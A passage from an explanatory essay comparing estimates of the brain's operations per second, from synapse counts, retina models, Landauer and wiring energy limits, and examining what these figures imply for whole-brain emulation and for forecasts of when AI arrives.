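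In an alternative estimate, Sandberg grouped the cortex into about 10^8 columns of around 100 neurons each. He assumed that each column links to 1 per cent of the others and that each link carries 100 spikes per second. That makes 10^16 events per second, the same figure Merkle got by counting synapses. Sandberg's estimate again depends on multiplying the number of connections by a high firing rate, and at one spike per second it would fall to 10^14.

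Both retina estimates leave out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion, signalling when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapting to changes in light. Carlsmith therefore looked at two neural networks trained to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells. A 2019 network for salamander cells needed about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, and a 2017 network for primate cells about 10^8. For a million fibres, that comes to 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith then scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons, volume, mass, energy use or number of synapses. These scaling factors ranged from 1,000 to 10^6, giving 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

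These high figures are weak evidence that the brain needs so much computation. Predicting exact spikes is harder than detecting edges, and the researchers had not tried to find the smallest network that could do it. The computation per cell in the salamander network also depends on how many cells share its first layer. Carlsmith assumed 2,500, but with the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, the network would use about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. An efficient image classifier can identify the main object in ten pictures per second with about 10^10 FLOP/s, the same amount Merkle allowed for the whole retina.

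Researchers have since applied the same approach to other abilities. Carlsmith lists Eric Drexler's estimates of 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain, based on speech recognition and translation software. Kurzweil estimated 10^14 FLOP/s from the localisation of sounds. Each estimate depends on a guess at the fraction of the brain that does the task. Carlsmith's own estimates from image classifiers ranged from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and he doubted that such fractions have a clear meaning.

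### The Landauer ceiling

Physics sets a limit of a different kind. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat. (The principle is the work of the physicist Rolf Landauer, not of the Thomas Landauer whose memory research Merkle had used.) A device that could have been in either of two states ends up in one, so its entropy, a measure of disorder, falls. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, and that takes heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin:

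kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10^-21 joules ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

Sandberg gave a higher ceiling in 2016, 1.6 × 10^22, because he divided the same 20 watts by 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. Using the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm gives that energy, so he probably did this. The lower ceiling is correct.

For a conventional computer, a limit on bit erasures is easy to convert into a limit on FLOP/s. A FLOP turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits unless the machine keeps a copy of an input. With 8-bit numbers, the limit is 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Existing multiplier circuits also erase intermediate results, about 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

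The brain may erase very little information when it computes. A computation that keeps enough information to run backwards need not erase any. Carlsmith's example is splitting a number into its two prime factors. Multiplying the factors recovers the number, so the task requires no erasure in principle, yet a computer needs many FLOPs to do it. A brain that erased very little could therefore do work that would take a computer more FLOPs than the ceiling.

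Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought this unlikely. Perception discards a great deal of information: to decide which way to dodge a flying rock, the brain throws away nearly everything about the light that reached the eye. Neurons also give off far more heat than a machine designed to avoid erasure would. These facts about brains are good reasons to expect the ceiling to hold, but Landauer's principle alone would not establish it.

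The ceiling is also very loose. Sandberg used a model in which a neuron loses about one bit of information per spike. At one spike per second, 100 billion neurons would lose 10^11 bits per second, about 11 orders of magnitude below what 20 watts would allow.

Merkle's 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump is about 1.7 million times kT ln 2, mainly because each jump involves about 600,000 sodium ions and his formula assigns roughly 2 kT to each. A device that signalled with fewer charges could use much less energy. His figure therefore depends on how neurons are built, and another machine could move signals further on the same 10 watts without violating any law of physics.

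### The cost of wiring

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, estimated that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limits on efficiency, about the same gap as for Merkle's jump. Jacob Cannell disagreed, arguing in essays on brain efficiency that a realistic limit is far above kT ln 2, largely because of the energy needed to move signals.

Cannell argued that reliably erasing a bit takes about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), around 50 times the Landauer minimum. A synapse multiplies a signal by a variable strength, and he estimated that doing this in analogue form, with the precision of an 8-bit number, takes about 6,000 electronvolts. He also argued that communication between components accounts for most of the energy used, because ordinary wires lose energy along their whole length.

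*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each part. A machine can recover some of the energy that represents a bit, so even a reliable erasure need only dissipate kT ln 2. Physics does not require multiplication to be analogue, and the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and a machine could in principle recover the energy that set it moving. Optical links and superconducting wires already show that signals can travel with very little loss.

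Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which erase bits freely and send signals through ordinary wires, and he accepted that he should say so more consistently. By Lennie's figures, a spike's arrival at a synapse uses about 53,000 electronvolts, which is about nine times Cannell's 6,000 but more than 160,000 times the reply's 0.32. Both comparisons can be correct, because Cannell's figure is for a machine engineers know how to build and the reply's is for the best that physics permits. The reply is right about thermodynamics, but Cannell's narrower claim about conventional computers remains plausible. Carlsmith reports that digital computers use 10^5 to 10^6 times the Landauer minimum per bit erased, and that their designers expect progress to level off between 10^3 and 10^5 times that minimum.

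### Which estimates are independent

The synapse counts by Merkle, Bostrom, Kurzweil, AI Impacts and Carlsmith all multiply a number of connections by a rate. AI Impacts called its estimate a "relatively independent" complement to estimates based on computation. That is true in relation to the retina method, but because the estimate is itself a synapse count, its overlap with Carlsmith's range mainly shows that both used similar numbers of synapses and firing rates. The retina estimates all use the same figure of a million fibres, and Carlsmith's versions with neural networks change only the amount of computation per fibre before applying the same kinds of scaling factor.

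Merkle's limit on the distance that spikes can travel uses none of these inputs. Converting it into a number of synapse operations makes it less independent of them, because the conversion needs the number of synapses per millimetre. Calculations based on the energy of a whole spike also depend on the number of synapses per neuron, so when their results are close to that of a modern synapse count, part of the agreement comes from this shared input.

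The Landauer ceiling and Merkle's energy method have only one input in common, the brain's power, but the ceiling is so high that almost any estimate is below it. The most informative comparison is between Merkle's energy and retina estimates, which share no inputs. The middle of his retina range is 10^13, about 200 times lower than his energy estimate of 2 × 10^15, though the two estimates are for different kinds of operations.

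## What the number can support in arguments about brain emulation and AI timelines

Merkle made his estimate to compare brains with machines. He wrote that hardware would soon perform more operations per second than the brain, and gave as an example the TF-1, a supercomputer that IBM was building and that he expected to be working in 1991. Its planned speed was 10^12 FLOP/s, only a tenth of the lower end of his range for the brain.

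The TF-1 seems never to have run. Denneau, Hochschild and Schichman (1988) described part of its design in *The Switching Network of the TF-1 Parallel Supercomputer*, and Denneau went on to design the hardware of Vulcan, another IBM machine with the same target speed. Snir (2001) writes in *Scalable Parallel Systems* that IBM's researchers dropped Vulcan in 1992, just as its hardware was becoming available, to work on a commercial product called the SP. Intel built the first computer to reach 10^12 FLOP/s, ASCI Red, which TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* lists at 1.068 × 10^12 in June 1997, six years after the date Merkle gave.

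His other forecast looked much further ahead, to a desktop computer that used mature nanotechnology to perform 10^25 gate operations per second. A gate operation is one switching of a logic gate, the simplest working part of a computer circuit. Merkle equated this machine with "a billion to a trillion human beings", and his division is correct:

10^25 ÷ 10^16 = 10^9 people

10^25 ÷ 10^13 = 10^12 people

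However, the division counts one gate operation as one brain operation. A gate combines a bit or two, while a synapse adjusts a signal by the strength of a connection, which takes hundreds of gates to do digitally, even with 8-bit numbers. If replacing one synapse operation takes 1,000 gate operations, the desktop has the computing power of a million to a billion people. Also, if every gate operation erased one bit, Landauer's principle would require the machine to give off at least 30 kilowatts of heat, so a desktop version would need gates that avoid most erasure.

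### Donaldson's objections

Thomas Donaldson questioned what the number signified. According to Merkle's reply, he argued that a computer also needs software, and that its designers have to know how to connect a large number of gates into a device that can do what the brain does. A machine designed for one problem will beat an equally complex machine designed for another on that problem, so a benchmark score is a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Donaldson also argued that much of what people knew about serial computing would not help with parallel machines.

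Merkle largely accepted these points but thought they missed his own, which was that the brain's existence sets a lower bound on what a system of given complexity can accomplish. A device with a million times the brain's raw capacity, built for a task that brains already do, should do the task a million times faster or work on a million cases at once. He thought such margins were realistic because neurons have a basic delay of about a millisecond, and he expected future computers to have a delay of under a nanosecond.

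An upper bound on the brain's activity is the right kind of figure for showing that a machine is fast enough to do the brain's work. It can't show that a machine is too slow, because a better design might need far fewer operations. Carlsmith makes the same point about all the methods he reviewed. They can give evidence that a certain amount of computing is enough, but they don't directly indicate the minimum.

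Merkle's argument also depends on a bracketed condition, that the designer can "peek" at the brain's design and take its good ideas. He expected this to become possible once people could image a brain with molecular precision. They could then copy what each small region does and connect the copies in the brain's own pattern, even without understanding it. He thought researchers would more likely combine clues from the brain with what they learned from writing intelligent programs. Direct copying was his fallback if understanding never came, but it requires much more computing power than his estimate.

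### What an emulation would need

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) examined this kind of copying in detail in *Whole Brain Emulation*. The report grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, where Merkle was a participant. They shared his view that an emulation does not require understanding the whole brain. It needs a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules for how their states change from moment to moment.

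How much of that detail matters is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom compare brain emulation with running old software on a new computer. The new machine can skip many of the old one's internal steps when reproducing the result of a calculation, but it may have to simulate the old one's electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect.

Their survey of earlier estimates includes Merkle's figures, but they calculate what an emulation needs from the level of detail in the model instead. The table gives four of their levels, with the earliest year in which they expected a million dollars to buy a fast enough computer. The third column is a new calculation.

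| What the model represents | FLOP/s | Multiple of Merkle's 2 × 10^15 | Year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 0.5 | 2008 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 | 500 | 2019 |
| Electrical behaviour along each neuron's membrane | 10^22 | 5 million | 2033 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 5 × 10^27 | 2111 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's dates imply that computing power per dollar doubles about every 1.1 years, which was too optimistic. In 2020, Carlsmith put the price of a V100 chip, which performs 10^14 FLOP/s, at roughly $10,000. At that price, a million dollars spent only on chips bought about 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of what Sandberg and Bostrom had expected for 2019.

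A simulation can need far more operations than the process it copies because it has to calculate changes that happen physically in the original. When a channel opens in a neuron's membrane, ions flow through it and change the voltage. A computer simulating this has to divide time into short steps and calculate the new voltage at each one, including the many steps in which little happens.

A more recent estimate shows how quickly this adds up. Zanichelli, Schons, Freeman and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed progress on emulating five organisms, from a worm with about 300 neurons to humans. In the more detailed of two scenarios for the human brain, they model each neuron as five electrical compartments. Running this in real time takes 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 7,000 times Merkle's figure, and synapses account for 98 per cent of it. If the model updates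 each of 170 trillion synapses every tenth of a millisecond, the total implies about eight FLOPs per update:

1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 10^4 updates per second × 8 FLOPs ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

At Lennie's sustainable firing rate, a synapse receives a spike about once every six seconds. The model would update it around 60,000 times between spikes. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives can avoid most of these updates, so the computing power required depends heavily on how programmers write the simulation.

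An estimate in operations per second leaves out memory, which may limit brain emulation more than speed does. Carlsmith reports that when Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, storing the strength of every synapse would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 10,000 terabytes would take 125,000 of them.

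Brain emulation can fail even when computing power is plentiful, as the nematode worm *C. elegans* shows. The worm has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had a map of them since 1986. At the same eight FLOPs per synapse every tenth of a millisecond, simulating its synapses would take less than 10^9 FLOP/s, which a phone can supply. Yet Carlsmith found in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of contexts. The most advanced model since then reproduces basic movement but can't learn. Researchers lack knowledge of how the connections work and change, which a wiring map does not supply.

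### Forecasts from hardware parity

Merkle gave no date for human-level AI, but Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil did. Their best-known forecasts plot how much computing a fixed sum of money buys each year, extend the curve into the future, and find the year in which it reaches an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1998 Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s. In 1999 Kurzweil expected personal computers to reach it by about 2020.

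This method tolerates large errors in the brain estimate because computing power grows exponentially. The change in the forecast date is:

years of change = doubling time × log2(new estimate ÷ old estimate)

If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the forecast date by less than seven years. Merkle's range, which spans a factor of 1,000, covers about 20 years. A forecaster who only wanted to get the generation right could therefore use a very rough figure for the brain.

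These forecasts did fairly well as predictions about hardware. The V100 reached Moravec's 10^14 operations per second by 2020, if one FLOP counts as one of his instructions, although at $10,000 it was more expensive than most personal computers. But human-level AI will arrive when hardware matches the brain only if the software is ready by then. Both men knew this. According to Carlsmith, Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software, and Moravec argued that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

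Moravec's view had a reasonable basis. Cheaper computing lets researchers try more ideas and run methods that were previously too slow, so progress in software may follow progress in hardware. The date when computers match the brain estimate is therefore a plausible guide to when the research becomes feasible, but the delay before it succeeds is unknown, and the estimate doesn't help predict it.

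### Carlsmith and the cost of training

Carlsmith wrote his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI systems would be able to do various human tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts. He groups Merkle's energy figure with estimates from synapse counts rather than with physical limits such as the Landauer ceiling. This grouping is right because the figure depends on how neurons are built.

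Carlsmith found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the brain's performance. He gave less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10^21. Merkle's 2 × 10^15 is twice Carlsmith's 10^15. The closeness is mild support at best, because Carlsmith's number rests largely on counts of synapses and spikes, and Merkle's is in different units.

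Carlsmith denied that his estimate meant human-level AI was close, even though the speed of a single $10,000 chip was already within his plausible range. A computer also needs enough memory and has to move data to the right place quickly, and somebody still has to create the software. In machine learning, developers do this by training a system on many examples, which takes far more computing than running the trained system. He gives the example of the image classifier ResNet-152, which uses about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

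His colleague Ajeya Cotra turned this objection into a forecasting method in a draft report, also from 2020. She used the brain estimate to guess how much computing a sufficiently capable AI model would need while running, and then estimated how long it would have to run during training:

training FLOPs = FLOP/s of the model × seconds per training example × number of examples

Suppose a model runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^14 examples, figures chosen only for illustration. If it can learn something from each second of activity, training takes 10^29 FLOPs. If it has to work for an hour before it finds out whether it did well, training takes 3.6 × 10^32 FLOPs. Using Merkle's 2 × 10^15 would double both totals, but going from a second to an hour multiplies the total by 3,600. Cotra compared totals like these with projections of hardware prices, the efficiency of training methods and companies'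 willingness to spend, which gave her a probability for each year.

In this framework, the brain estimate is one of several inputs, and often not the most uncertain. In 2022, for example, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 without citing a new estimate of the brain's speed. Her reasons included a lower bar for what would count as transformative and greater confidence that training on short tasks would be enough.

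A brain running at Merkle's figure would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations by the age of 30 (about 10^9 seconds). By 2023, developers had trained AI models with more FLOPs than that. Those models outdid most people at some tasks but failed at others that people find easy, so using that many operations in training did not give them the abilities of an adult.

### The record since 1989

If one FLOP counts as one brain operation, supercomputers passed through Merkle's whole range in about eleven years. IBM's ASCI White had a peak speed of 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s when it topped the world ranking in November 2000 (Moreira, *IBM RS/6000 SP*, 2011), and Japan's K computer passed 10^16 FLOP/s in 2011. Neither machine had anything like human abilities, and no existing program could have provided them. On this evidence, Donaldson was right that we can infer little about what a computer can do from the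 number alone.

Hardware has since far exceeded Merkle's range. One H100 GPU performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with the 16-bit numbers common in AI, or 6.7 × 10^13 with 32-bit numbers. Company clusters reached 100,000 H100s in 2024, and a cluster that size has a peak speed of about 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 10,000 times the top of the range. Sandberg calls such comparisons "apples-to-oranges".

The computing that AI models need while running is better evidence for Merkle's side. A language model uses about two FLOPs per active parameter (an adjustable number that it uses at that step) for each token, or fragment of text, that it writes. With 10^11 active parameters and 50 tokens per second, the sum is:

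2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s

That is the bottom of Merkle's range, and a model ten times larger would still be well inside it. By 2026, AI models could write complex software and solve difficult competition mathematics, two of Carlsmith's 2020 examples of cognitive tasks the human brain can perform. For tasks like these, hardware within Merkle's range has turned out to be enough with the right software. This doesn't show that such hardware is enough for everything a brain does, and it doesn't establish a minimum, since smaller models may learn to do the same work.

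The hardware to run such models existed years before the models did, and developers needed much larger machines to train them than to run them. An observer in 2011 who knew only the K computer's speed and Merkle's range could have inferred that the machine might run capable software, but not when anyone would write that software or how much training it would take.

Forecasters can now measure AI systems directly, which has made the brain comparison less useful for setting dates. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, relied partly on the research group METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. It extended the trend in those measurements and allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Epoch AI, another research group, combines scores from many benchmarks into an index of capability that forecasters can extrapolate. Neither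 approach requires an estimate of the brain's operations per second, though benchmarks may not represent real work and trends can change.
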